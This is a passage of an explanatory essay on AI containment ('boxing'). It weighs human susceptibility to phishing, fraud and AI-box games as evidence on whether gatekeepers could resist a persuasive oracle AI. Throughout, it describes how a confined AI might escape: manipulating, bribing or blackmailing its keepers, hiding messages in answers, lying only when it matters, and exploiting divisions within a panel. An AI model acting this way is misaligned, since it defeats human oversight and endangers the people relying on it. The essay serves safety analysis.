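# Human susceptibility to social engineering as evidence about confining a persuasive AI

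## The question: can people safely read what a persuasive AI writes?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an artificial intelligence that can act on the world only by answering questions. It cannot send email, move money or run programs on other people's machines. A person reads its answer and decides what to do. The oracle is hypothetical, and writers usually imagine it as far more capable than any human. A commercial chatbot that browses the web and runs code is not an oracle. In *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong (2013) compared the oracle with two other imagined designs, a "genie" that tries to carry out its owner's wishes and a "sovereign" that acts on goals of its own. Both seemed obviously dangerous to him, and he set out to examine whether the oracle was as much safer as it seemed.

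People propose oracles because they do not know how to make a more active machine safe. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, saw no strong reason to expect artificial intelligence to stop at the human level. A system well past that level would have great power to direct the future toward whatever goals it had, and making such a system safe in general had turned out considerably harder than researchers expected. Confinement offers a way to get some use out of the machine in the meantime. A drug company could ask an oracle for a molecule and have its own chemists make it, so the machine would not need access to a laboratory. The idea is still current. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that its developers would explicitly train to be non-agentic, meaning roughly that it would answer queries without pursuing aims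 of its own.

This kind of confinement is usually called boxing. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, split it into two problems: keeping the AI from interacting with the world, and keeping it from convincing its keepers to let it out. Better engineering may help with the first problem, but the second concerns people. As *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) points out, an oracle can influence the world only through its user. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume a perfect box and argue that a knowledgeable enough oracle might still trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. It might pretend to be benevolent, use blackmail or bribery, or give answers whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

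A gatekeeper is someone who reads an oracle's answers and decides what to believe, pass on or act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the word in 2002 for a role in a game he devised, in which one player poses as a boxed AI and tries to talk the other, the gatekeeper, into releasing it. A panel is a fixed group of gatekeepers who read the same oracle's answers over a long period.

Some designs would rely less on the gatekeeper. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual oracle", a small random share of the answers never reaches a human. An automatic system scores each hidden answer against what actually happens and rewards the oracle accordingly. In every other case, the oracle shuts down with no reward before anyone reads its answer. Because only unread answers are rewarded, the oracle gains nothing by writing text that influences a reader. Their other design, the "low-bandwidth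 oracle", picks its answer from a short list that its designers believe to be safe, which could be as limited as "yes" or "no".

Both designs have drawbacks. The counterfactual oracle can answer only questions whose answers an automatic check can later score, and it stays safe only as long as nobody can manipulate the check. The low-bandwidth oracle cannot write out a proof or explain a treatment plan. Anyone who wants free-form answers to open questions must still rely on the reader to resist manipulation.

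### Social engineering and its common forms

Nobody has yet observed a gatekeeper dealing with a superhuman oracle, but there is a long record of outsiders talking people into failing at their duty, a practice security specialists call social engineering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, defines it as an attempt to trick someone into revealing information, such as a password, that an attacker can use against systems or networks. A security control that ATO Pathways reproduces also covers tricking someone into taking an action, and it includes tailgating, as when an employee unlocks a door and holds it open for a stranger carrying boxes.

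Even this definition is too narrow for gatekeepers, because blackmail and friendship need not involve a trick. In their case, social engineering means getting a person to act against their duty or interest by deceiving or otherwise influencing them, rather than by attacking a machine.

Phishing is social engineering by message. An attacker sends a deceptive email or text to get the recipient to click a link, open a file or give up a password. For example, an employee might get an email about a change to the vacation policy that appears to come from the personnel department, with a link to a counterfeit login page. The story in the message, here the policy change, is called the lure. Many organisations send harmless phishing messages to their own staff to test or train them. These simulated phishing campaigns appeal to researchers because the sender knows exactly who received which message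 and what they did with it.

Pretexting means using an invented identity or situation to get access, information or help. In *Obtaining Confidential Financial Information by Pretexting*, Thompson (1998) told a committee of the US Congress that private investigators coined the term. His example was an investigator who gets a bank balance by posing as the account holder.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break an organisation's defences. Testers often attack software, but they can also attack people. NIST gives the example of a tester who calls the help desk, poses as a user and asks for a password reset. Two of the definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry add that assessors typically work under specific constraints. A hired tester does not threaten the receptionist's family or spend two years becoming her friend, so if the tester fails to fool her, that is weak evidence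 that she would resist a manipulator willing to do either.

### Rates, and the cases behind them

All of this research counts compromises, which are cases where the target does what the manipulator wanted. A base rate is how often that happens in a known set of past cases, called the reference class.

Suppose a firm has 100 clerks who all know the code to the front door. Once a month a caller with a false story rings every clerk and asks for the code, and every month three clerks give it out. The per-attempt rate, which is the share of single attempts that end in compromise, is 3%. After a year the caller has made 1,200 calls and obtained the code 36 times. The cumulative rate is the share of clerks who have given out the code at least once over the whole series of calls. It is 3% if the same three clerks give it out every month, and 36% if no clerk gives it out twice. The difference hardly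 matters to the firm, because the caller needs the code from only one clerk and gets it from three every month.

Now suppose the firm hires a guard for its vault and wants to know how likely he is to give away the combination. The record of its own clerks suggests 3% per call. If vault guards elsewhere give in once in 500 calls, their record suggests 0.2%. Both figures are correct for the groups they describe, so the firm has to judge which group the new guard resembles, and arithmetic can't settle that. The same problem arises with gatekeepers. Someone who reads an oracle's answers for a living is not much like an office worker who clears her inbox between meetings, but it is debatable whether he is more like a prison officer or an investor listening to a plausible fund manager.

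### What counts as compromise

Rates from different fields also measure different events. *Social engineering security assessment*, a planning guide for testers, warns that "obtain sensitive information" is usually too vague a goal. It recommends measuring something tied to what the organisation already teaches, such as the percentage of employees who click on a link in a phishing-like email. That is good advice for a tester, but it means that the published rate depends on what the organisation's security programme happened to cover.

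An oracle with aims of its own might try to get a gatekeeper to release it or give it more access, such as an internet connection. It might also try to get people to adopt a plan that harms them or trust a false answer. The outcomes in the human data match some of these aims better than others.

| Where the cases come from | What counts as compromise | Nearest aim of an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated phishing | A click on a link, or an opened file | None closely; at most, getting a reader to pass something on unchecked |
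| Phishing with a fake login page; pretext calls | A surrendered password or other secret | More access |
| Fraud | A payment | Adoption of a harmful plan |
| Prisons | Contraband that a member of staff smuggles in | Release, or more access |
| Cult recruitment; persuasion experiments | A changed belief or allegiance | Trust in a false answer |

The click is the easiest of these to count but the weakest evidence about oracles. It takes a second, and the person who clicks has usually decided nothing important. Every definition in NIST's *phishing* entry concerns information the attacker wants, so a click alone is only a step towards the harm. A payment is better evidence, because the victim has heard a case, accepted it and given up something of value.

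Smuggling by prison staff is the closest match for a gatekeeper releasing the AI, because the officer knows the rule, knows that the person asking is a prisoner, and breaks the rule anyway. A changed belief may matter most, because a gatekeeper who trusts a false answer has broken no rule that he knows of and won't report a breach. It is also the hardest outcome to measure, since people change their minds for good reasons too.

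Clicks still matter, though. If gatekeepers routinely forward an oracle's code to engineers who run it, a moment's inattention might be enough to let the oracle out. Yudkowsky's game excludes this kind of success, because the player who poses as the AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. Tricking him into typing "You are out" does not count, and neither does getting him to accept a complex blueprint for a manufacturing device, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape. Yudkowsky chose this strict rule to test the strong claim that a superhuman AI could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. A real oracle would not have to meet that standard, so a gatekeeper could win the game despite doing something that would let a real AI escape.

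### The inference, and where people disagree about it

The inference examined here is that people who read the answers of an AI more persuasive than any human will eventually give in to it, because trained, expert and forewarned people regularly give in to ordinary human manipulators. If so, nobody should rely on these readers as a barrier.

Yudkowsky presented the disagreement as a dialogue. One speaker cannot imagine anything that even a superhuman machine could say to change his mind, because he can always say no. The other replies that the machine would make him want to let it out. Both argue from what they can or cannot imagine. Armstrong and O'Rourke thought it unclear how easy it is to manipulate humans through answers, or what precautions people would take when using an oracle. Evidence of human susceptibility to social engineering bears on that uncertainty.

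Gatekeepers would presumably get the best training available, so how well the failure rates of untrained office staff predict theirs depends partly on how much training helps. Those rates are weak evidence about gatekeepers if courses and practice bring failures close to zero, but better evidence than they appear if training lowers the rate by only a few percentage points.

A gatekeeper would probably know the subject of the answers and would certainly have had forewarning, that is, been told before the attempt that someone would try to persuade or deceive them. Most phishing targets have at best a general warning and no particular reason to distrust the message in front of them. People who know what is coming may rarely fall for it, or they may relax once they have satisfied themselves that a particular answer is harmless.

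The oracle is also captive. It cannot walk away, pick an easier target or turn up in person, and the gatekeeper controls whether it is released. Optimists think this gives the gatekeeper a decisive advantage that fraud victims lack. Prison officers have the same advantage over inmates, so their record of resisting manipulation is a fairly direct test of that view.

People also disagree about how deeply persuasion can change someone. The speaker who can "always just say no" assumes that he will still want to say no at the end of the conversation. A successful lure does not change its victim's values, so cult recruitment is the obvious place to look for evidence of deeper influence, and of how often recruitment works on people who did not seek it out.

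Repetition matters because a panel would read answers for months or years. Even a tiny chance of success per attempt can grow into a large cumulative chance, but how fast it grows depends on whether the attempts are independent. They may not be, because gatekeepers may learn from failed attempts.

The last disagreement is over whether evidence about human manipulators applies to an AI. If the AI is more persuasive than they are, their success rates seem to be a minimum for its own. But an oracle lacks much of what human manipulators use, including a face, accomplices and a believable claim to be the reader's boss. Its readers also know that they are dealing with a machine, and one might expect this to put them on their guard.

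*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) reports a small test in which 520 people discussed subjective personal questions with a language model. The researchers told 266 of them that it was an AI and led the other 254 to think it was a person. Decisions shifted by almost the same amount in both groups, 1.03 on the study's measure among those who knew and 1.06 among those who did not, so being told it was an AI gave no visible protection. But these participants had nothing to guard, unlike a gatekeeper whose job is to expect manipulation.

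## The case that human gatekeepers will fail

Yudkowsky's case against boxing is that people are the weak point. In his dialogue, one speaker replies that however much security the designers put on the box, "Humans are not secure." Armstrong agreed in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where he called social engineering the oracle's most dangerous tool and its fastest way of getting power. He supported surrounding the machine with explosives and burying it in a concrete bunker, but he did not think anyone could call a superintelligence safe "merely because it is boxed". In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom judged that even an oracle presents considerable challenges.

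Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. Ordinary people regularly manipulate trained people into acting against their duty or interest.
2. An AI more persuasive than any human is at least as good at this as they are.
3. An oracle is useful only if somebody reads its answers.
4. So gatekeepers will fail at least as often as trained people already fail against human manipulators.

Premise 1 is a claim about the human record, and evidence from simulated phishing, penetration tests, fraud and prisons all bears on it.

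Premise 2 is partly true by definition, since the argument concerns an AI that is more persuasive than any human, but the definition doesn't show that anyone could build one. Armstrong thought that even a machine of roughly human ability would have large advantages in conversation. If it reasoned a thousand times faster than a person, a gatekeeper who took one minute to type a reply would give it the equivalent of almost 17 hours to plan its next message. Its owners could train one copy in a skill and duplicate it, or save the machine when it was dealing unusually well with a group and reload that version whenever they liked. Armstrong suggested thinking of the oracle as "a committee of extremely smart and convincing people" who work together perfectly at high speed. These advantages explain why he expected it to beat a lone human, though they don't measure how persuasive it would be.

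Premise 3 is about design. Armstrong expected a low-bandwidth oracle, limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", to need considerably longer to manipulate anyone. But people who want more from each answer will be tempted to loosen the limit. Letting the oracle state a probability to three significant figures makes it more useful, but it can then choose among roughly a thousand answers instead of three, which gives it more room to pass on a hidden message. Even one-word answers can steer people, because people act on them.

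The argument also assumes that the oracle would want to manipulate people, since Armstrong wrote that it would find a way to persuade or trick them "if it wanted to". But he worried that training could accidentally teach it how. When developers reward a machine for responses that people like, it learns which responses bring rewards and builds a detailed model of the people giving them. It would then have had a lot of practice at influencing people before it met its first gatekeeper.

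Armstrong also thought that good character would not protect gatekeepers from persuasion. An advanced oracle could offer a world without poverty, war or disease, so an altruistic gatekeeper would have as much reason to listen as a greedy one. Confinement could also fail without a bad decision by any gatekeeper, because the oracle might supply excellent technology with a hidden flaw or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to turn it off.

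### The step from the human rate to the oracle's

The conclusion that human gatekeepers will fail does not quite follow from the premises. A better manipulator will outperform human manipulators under the same conditions, but an oracle, unlike them, cannot meet its victim or pose as a colleague.

Suppose con artists who meet people face to face get money from 5 in every 100, while those who can only send anonymous text get it from 1 in 100. An oracle three times as good as any human at persuading people by text would succeed with 3 in 100, still fewer than the con artists who work face to face. To conclude that the oracle would succeed at least as often as they do, one has to assume that its extra skill makes up for whatever it loses through confinement.

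One reply from people who expect gatekeepers to fail is that the difference in skill would be so large that the conditions would hardly matter, and that an oracle also has some advantages over a fraudster. A fraudster who promises a cure for a disease is usually lying, but an oracle might be able to provide one. This reply is plausible for a vastly superhuman machine but much less so for one only slightly more persuasive than the best humans, and the argument is supposed to cover both.

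The other reply is that Yudkowsky has already tested this without most of a social engineer's usual advantages. In his game, an ordinary human uses only text to try to persuade a gatekeeper who knows exactly what is coming. If the human sometimes wins, people can fail even under conditions fairly close to an oracle's.

### The AI-box experiments

The two players talk in a private text chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky's rules let the gatekeeper resist in any way, including by ignoring logic or dropping out of character, but the gatekeeper must keep talking. The AI player may lie freely but cannot offer or threaten anything outside the game. The AI player also decides what happens in the imagined world. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and both then treat it as real. The gatekeeper may not consult friends, and neither player may reveal what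 they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after his first two games. The only agreed rules in those games were secrecy and the two-hour minimum, although he says he followed the AI player's rules in both.

He played those games in March and July 2002, and both gatekeepers let him out. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

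In 2013 Tuxedage, a pseudonymous member of the online forum LessWrong, played a series of AI box games under stricter rules. As described in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, he banned gatekeepers from browsing the web during the game or typing "k" after every message without reading it. One of the two wins in the title came when he played the gatekeeper. As the AI, he won two of his five games that year. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a game against a housemate called Ra. Datawitch was certain of winning beforehand but gave up after about four hours.

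| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | Nathan Russell; David McFadzean | $10 and $20, paid to the gatekeeper for holding out | Released both times |
| Yudkowsky, later | Three people who offered to pay | Thousands of dollars, paid to Yudkowsky if released | Released once, held twice |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more if released | Released |
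| Tuxedage, 2013 | Alexei; an anonymous player | $300 to play, $750 if released | Held both times |
| Ra, 2024 | Datawitch | None | Released |

Armstrong cited Yudkowsky's record as three wins in five attempts, with a $10 reward for gatekeepers who held out, but the stakes were not always so low. Yudkowsky won both games in which the gatekeeper had $10 or $20 to lose, and only one of the three in which the gatekeeper had thousands of dollars to lose. The gatekeeper who lost that one wrote afterwards that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious reason outside the game to win. This makes it hard to apply the results to an actual oracle, whose gatekeeper would have a very serious reason to say no.

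The players changed along with the stakes, however. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI could persuade them. The people who offered large sums struck him as merely curious rather than sincerely convinced. Either difference could explain his losses, and five games are too few to tell which did. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

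No one knows how many games people have played either, so it is hard to get a base rate. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as a gatekeeper and wondered whether others who "predictably" won had never reported it. Tuxedage believed that the AI player had lost nearly all of the many games so far, and told gatekeepers that they should win by default. Another LessWrong member remembered reading about a series in which all but one of the gatekeepers gave in, but warned that the memory was "extremely fallible". Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

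Secrecy makes the wins harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted it because he expected people who read a transcript to say they would never have fallen for that particular argument, and to go on believing themselves immune. That is a reasonable concern, since a different gatekeeper would presumably have faced a different argument. But outsiders can't tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded, took a private payment, or gave in because a win for the AI would be good publicity for AI safety. Yudkowsky says he did not bribe anyone or use any special trick. In some of Tuxedage's games, a third person read the log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. That makes cheating less likely, but it does not show whether the winning argument would work outside a game.

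Secrecy also keeps gatekeepers from preparing. The anonymous gatekeeper who played against Tuxedage in 2013 had read his earlier posts, which described his general approach but not his arguments. According to Tuxedage, the gatekeeper used the posts to guess his tactics and mislead him, and held out for five hours. The gatekeeper thought Tuxedage might well have won if he had published less. Anyone employing real gatekeepers would want to teach them the lessons of earlier attempts.

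The games do show fairly well that people are bad at predicting their own resistance to persuasion. Before playing Tuxedage, Alexei put his chance of losing at 2%, and the anonymous player put theirs below 1%. Both won but said they had come close to giving in. Alexei believed he would have lost if Tuxedage had not agreed to let the gatekeeper decide the facts of the imagined world. He concluded that failing to think of a persuasive argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely one is to be persuaded. Yudkowsky had made the same point in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, where he argued that when people can't think of an argument that would convince them, it only means their brains have searched for one and not found it yet.

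This matters because the confident speaker in his dialogue says there is *no chance* that he could be persuaded. One genuine loss by someone equally confident is enough to undermine that certainty. Supporting the claim that gatekeepers would usually fail would take a much larger sample, which nobody has.

Datawitch thought the game was at least weak evidence about a superhuman machine, because the AI player is so heavily handicapped. A real gatekeeper would have to hold out through eight-hour shifts against something much cleverer than Ra, and a real oracle might escape without anyone's consent. But Datawitch also knew that letting Ra out would harm nobody. Some of these differences make real confinement harder than the game and the last makes it easier, and there is no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Two readers of Datawitch's post offered to risk $10,000 against $1,000 that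 no human could talk them into a release. A few dozen games on those terms would be better evidence than all of the games above, because the gatekeepers would have more to lose.

After thinking about it for a while, SoundLogic, the gatekeeper whom Tuxedage beat, no longer stood by the decision to let the AI out. SoundLogic did not regard it as a momentary lapse, though, and suggested that Tuxedage had induced a "phase" of wanting to release the AI. People can usually recover from a phase like that, but a gatekeeper who releases a real and dangerous oracle during one might not get the chance to reverse the decision.

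### Would more gatekeepers help?

Yudkowsky's rules give one person sole power to release the AI, which is poor security. Anyone who already believed the AI was dangerous and persuasive would appoint several gatekeepers and require most of them to agree before releasing it. A group of people who distrust each other should be harder to persuade than one person alone.

But each additional gatekeeper is another target, with weaknesses that the others may not have. If the project first hired the most resistant person it could find, everyone it adds will probably be easier to persuade. The oracle can begin with the weakest gatekeeper. Once it has persuaded that person, it has an ally who can do what it cannot, such as taking a colleague aside after work or shouting at someone who disagrees. Armstrong expected an oracle to exploit rivalries and institutional weaknesses more skilfully than any human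 could.

A larger panel could make an oracle's release harder while making other kinds of compromise easier. If every member must approve a release, each new member is one more person to convince, and the rule probably helps even if some members influence each other. But it takes only one reader to smuggle out code or act on a false answer, and each new member makes that more likely, even without the effect of reading answers for years. Yudkowsky suggested several versions of his game with a committee, including one in which the AI can talk secretly to each member, who may then report the conversation truthfully or falsely to the rest, but he said he did not have time to run them.

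Armstrong still considered a good physical box a definite achievement, because it leaves manipulation as the only way out. Its owners can also add checks that do not depend on how a reader feels during a conversation. He proposed asking the oracle only questions that people could eventually solve for themselves, then picking perhaps a thousand of its answers at random and testing them exhaustively. This would catch an oracle that lied often, but it would be much less useful against one that needed to lie only once. If the oracle had given 10,000 answers, testing a thousand of them would have a 90% chance of missing the one false answer.

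## The case that the human record says less than it seems to

The argument that gatekeepers will fail starts from how often ordinary people manipulate trained staff. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, thinks people are much harder to mislead than the famous cases suggest. Security engineers are more willing to accept that staff will keep being deceived, but they try to limit the damage one deceived person can do rather than conclude that people are useless as a barrier.

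### How people check what they are told

Mercier's view grew out of an evolutionary argument in *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), a paper he co-wrote. The argument is that a speaker gains by saying whatever produces the effect she wants, true or not, while a listener usually gains only if it is true. If speakers misled people too often, listening would not be worth the trouble. Yet humans rely on each other's word constantly, so they must calibrate their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average. Sperber and colleagues call the mental mechanisms that do this epistemic vigilance. They compare them to the way people walk through a crowd, barely noticing that they are watching for collisions until someone behaves oddly.

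Some experiments seemed to show that people believe first and doubt later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants whom the researchers distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov later used statements whose falsehood would tell people something useful, the automatic acceptance disappeared.

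This is only partly reassuring about gatekeepers. A gatekeeper would presumably notice a request for an internet connection, but he may be much less careful in checking the hundreds of seemingly unimportant details in a long technical answer.

Mercier (2017) describes three checks: people compare a message with what they already believe, judge whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and evaluate any arguments. He explained how these fit together in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Someone who hears that there is an elephant in her garden doubts it because of what she knows about elephants and gardens, but she may still accept it if she trusts the speaker or hears a good argument. Trust depends on incentives as well as knowledge, so nobody playing poker believes an opponent who advises them to fold, even if the opponent is a close friend. Without trust or a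 good argument, people mostly keep the view they had.

The poker example applies well to a gatekeeper. His employers have warned him that the oracle may try to get something he should not give it, so he has good reason to discount its advice. The plausibility check will help him less, because he can only check claims against what he already knows, and people want an oracle for questions they cannot answer themselves. If he rejects everything he can't check, he will be safe, but the oracle will be nearly useless.

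Argument could work for or against a gatekeeper. Mercier thinks it produces the most dramatic changes of mind. His favourite example is a group of mathematicians, including Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert, who by his account spent years looking for simple logical foundations for mathematics and gave up as soon as they read Kurt Gödel's proof that the project could not succeed. Mercier tells the story to show that people respond to reason. But a gatekeeper who would give up his life's work for a good enough argument might give up his instructions for one too, so he is safe only if he can tell a sound argument from one that merely looks sound.

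### Failed propaganda and advertising

Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. In the abstract of *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, he describes people as "largely immune to mass persuasion", although he accepts that some false beliefs spread.

Political campaigns provide some of the best figures. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reports that total spending in the 2024 US election cycle exceeded $15 billion. It cites Kalla and Broockman's 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments, which found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same researchers also found an average effect of zero. Commercial advertising does slightly better. In a large meta-analysis the paper quotes, a firm that spent 1% more on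 advertising typically sold about 0.1% more.

Mercier also disputes some well-known evidence that people are easily swayed. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, an experimenter told volunteers to give another person what appeared to be increasingly severe electric shocks, and about 60% continued to the end. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that this figure is probably inflated, because the volunteers who suspected a set-up were the most likely to go all the way. Among those who had no doubts, only about a quarter continued to the end, and the experimenter had to argue with them at length. The correction is fair, but a failure rate of one in four would still be far too high for people guarding a dangerous AI.

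More encouragingly, Mercier says that tired or distracted people mostly stop changing their minds. He adds that Chinese and Korean captors starved, beat and lectured prisoners during the Korean War and converted almost none of them. The eight-hour shifts that Datawitch imagined sound so dangerous because many people assume that exhaustion wears down resistance. If Mercier is right, a tired gatekeeper will be more stubborn than usual, but may also be more likely to overlook a harmful line of code.

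When false beliefs do spread, Mercier usually thinks it's because people were already inclined to believe them. He says about a third of the world's cultures have practised bloodletting, including many that never heard of the Greek and Roman doctors who recommended it. He also thinks most people who lose money trading shares from home didn't need persuading, because they were drawn to it as gamblers are to gambling.

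This explanation is plausible, but it could explain away almost any counterexample, since a successful manipulator usually offers people something they want. It is also less reassuring for gatekeepers than it sounds, because a gatekeeper who badly wants a cure for cancer is already inclined to believe that the oracle has one. If he acts on a false cure, it hardly matters whether the oracle persuaded him or he persuaded himself.

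Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, suggested that in a real counterexample, a meaningful number of people would hold a false belief and act on it to their own detriment, even though a couple of hours of sensible research would have shown them that it was probably false. The persuader would also have to have caused the belief, or Mercier's usual explanation could still apply. The cleanest test would assign people at random to hear the persuader or not. If attentive people with a lot to lose regularly gave in to a stranger they had no reason to trust, Mercier's account would be wrong. Fraud comes close to meeting these conditions, except that fraudsters do not choose their victims at random.

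### Doubts about superhuman persuasion

Mercier and several other researchers also doubt that AI will make persuasion much more powerful. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier argued that fears about AI-generated misinformation were overblown. Simon and Altay thought AI mattered far less in the 2024 elections than traditional influences such as politicians' willingness to lie.

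Much of this case concerns attention. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that even if an AI could write a more persuasive book than any human author, hardly anyone would read it. He also thought readers would still care who vouched for a claim and whose reputation would suffer if it were false. He agreed with Wiblin's suggestion that his view implied AI persuasiveness would level off not far above that of the most persuasive humans, but he admitted he did not know much about language models.

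In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon later accepted that chatbots can change people's opinions, mostly by producing arguments packed with information. But he doubted that people would engage with chatbots in the same way outside an experiment, noting that researchers had paid the participants to talk to them. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, described research with mixed practical results. It found chatbots as persuasive as traditional campaigning and cheaper, at $48 to $75 per voter against $100, but harder to scale up.

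The arguments about attention have almost no bearing on an oracle, whatever their merits in elections. A gatekeeper's job is to read every answer. He can also ask questions, which lets the oracle learn his objections and respond to them. Mercier himself said that the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade far more of his readers if he had time to talk to each of them, and an oracle with one gatekeeper can talk to him all day.

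The claim that persuasiveness levels off is more relevant. If a reader's response depends mostly on his existing beliefs and his distrust of the source, a more intelligent writer may gain very little, perhaps too little to offset what an oracle loses through confinement. Bocconi University reported research suggesting that language models may be approaching a ceiling on how persuasive a single political message can be. This gives the sceptics some support, but a gatekeeper would read thousands of messages, most of them not about politics.

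Sceptics now also have to answer *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), although a corrective conversation reversed the effect in the second study. Their view would be very hard to defend if each more capable model beat the best human persuaders by a wider margin, even with participants who distrusted it and would lose something valuable by giving in. If successive models levelled off slightly above the human level, the sceptics would have been right about a ceiling on persuasion. Even then, gatekeepers could be in danger, because the best human manipulators already succeed with some people.

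### The few who give in

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees with Mercier that people have greatly exaggerated how gullible the average person is, but rejects his claim that deception is therefore relatively rare and unsuccessful.

The two claims are easy to confuse because a persuader can fail with nearly everyone and still get what he wants. Suppose a man selling worthless shares calls 1,000 people, and ten hand over their savings. A study of his calls' average effect would find almost none. The average is the right measure for campaign research, because a candidate for office needs thousands of votes. But an oracle might need to persuade only one gatekeeper, much as a religious recruiter can be content with the few who say yes.

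Wiblin made a similar point in the interview. He thought a typical person ignores dubious financial schemes, but that the "one in 20" who is persuaded can get into a lot of trouble. The figure was offhand, but if it held for a particular appeal, a panel of ten people chosen at random would have a 40% chance of including at least one who would give in. If only one person in 100 would give in, the chance would still be almost 10%.

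Someone on Mercier's side could reply that a fraudster finds victims by trying thousands of people, whereas an oracle has to work with the few in front of it, and the project could reject anyone who seemed easy to persuade. This is a good reason not to apply fraud rates directly to gatekeepers. But screening works only if the people who would give in to an oracle also do badly on the test. In Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness*, the anthropologist Pascal Boyer discusses people who seem to have switched from their usual vigilance to recklessness about a particular belief. A hiring test might not reveal which subject would make a candidate reckless, and the oracle would have much longer to find out.

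### Planning for human error

Security specialists often treat people the way engineers sometimes treat a part that can break. They estimate how often people will fail and build the system to survive the failures, rather than wait for people who never fail.

A firm whose clerks gave a caller the front-door code three times a month would do better to assume that he has the code and lock anything valuable behind a second door that no clerk can open. Disciplining the clerks would not stop him from calling again with a better story. A similar rule in computer security, called least privilege, gives each employee access only to what the job requires. A thief who tricks one employee out of a password then gets into only a small part of the system. Staff who notice a fraudulent message and report it can reduce the damage further by warning colleagues who have not opened it yet.

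Suppose a company receives 200 false invoices a year, and its clerks pay 3% of them, or six. If each clerk can approve invoices of up to $50,000, the company could lose $300,000 a year. With training that halved the error rate, it could still lose $150,000. If clerks could instead approve only up to $1,000 on their own, the same six mistakes would cost at most $6,000. The limit would still cap the loss from each mistake if fraudsters became more persuasive, though the error rate might rise above 3%.

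Larger invoices could go to a second person. If he also misses 3% of the false ones and judges each one independently, about one false invoice in 1,100 will get past both people, or one every five or six years. But if he trusts the clerk and accepts half of what she has approved without checking it, three false invoices will get through every year. A second check therefore helps less if whatever fooled the first person also fools the second.

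A project could let its gatekeepers recommend an answer but not act on it. Someone who had never read the oracle's explanation could then try to reproduce the result, and engineers could run any code on a machine with no network connection. Even if gatekeepers fail as often as the pessimists believe, confinement need not fail with them, because a deceived gatekeeper would not have the power to release the oracle.

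The comparison with broken parts has limits, however. Unlike a bolt, an oracle could choose when to fail, answering honestly for years and deceiving its readers only when it mattered most. The harm it could do is also much harder to cap. The company knows that a clerk can lose no more than $1,000 on an invoice, but nobody can put a similar figure on the harm from a new molecule or a program that no human fully understands.

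Measuring the failure rate would be hard too. To be 95% confident that gatekeepers give in less than once in 1,000 attempts, a project would need about 3,000 independent attempts in which no gatekeeper gave in. The people making those attempts would also have to be as persuasive as the oracle, and by assumption no human is. A project therefore can't safely rely on a low failure rate, and has to put most of its effort into limiting what a deceived gatekeeper can do.

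Security tests can help show whether such limits work. If testers who fool one employee can usually reach whatever they want, the limits have little effect in practice, and there would be little reason to expect better ones around an oracle. The engineering view would be weakened just as much if second readers nearly always agreed with the first after seeing the same text. It would look much stronger if organisations whose staff regularly fell for lures seldom lost anything important as a result.

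## Does training protect people? Evidence from simulated phishing

If training made people very hard to fool, a project could teach its gatekeepers to resist an oracle and worry less about what a deceived gatekeeper might do. Many employers hope training will protect their office staff in the same way. They require everyone to take a yearly security course, and they send simulated phishing messages and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Security specialists call the second method embedded training. People see the lesson seconds after making a mistake, when they should be most willing to learn.

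An employer's own figures rarely show whether training works, because a fall in clicks over a year could have many causes besides the training. The best studies therefore include a control group of similar staff who receive the same simulated phishing messages but no training.

### Ten messages to hospital staff

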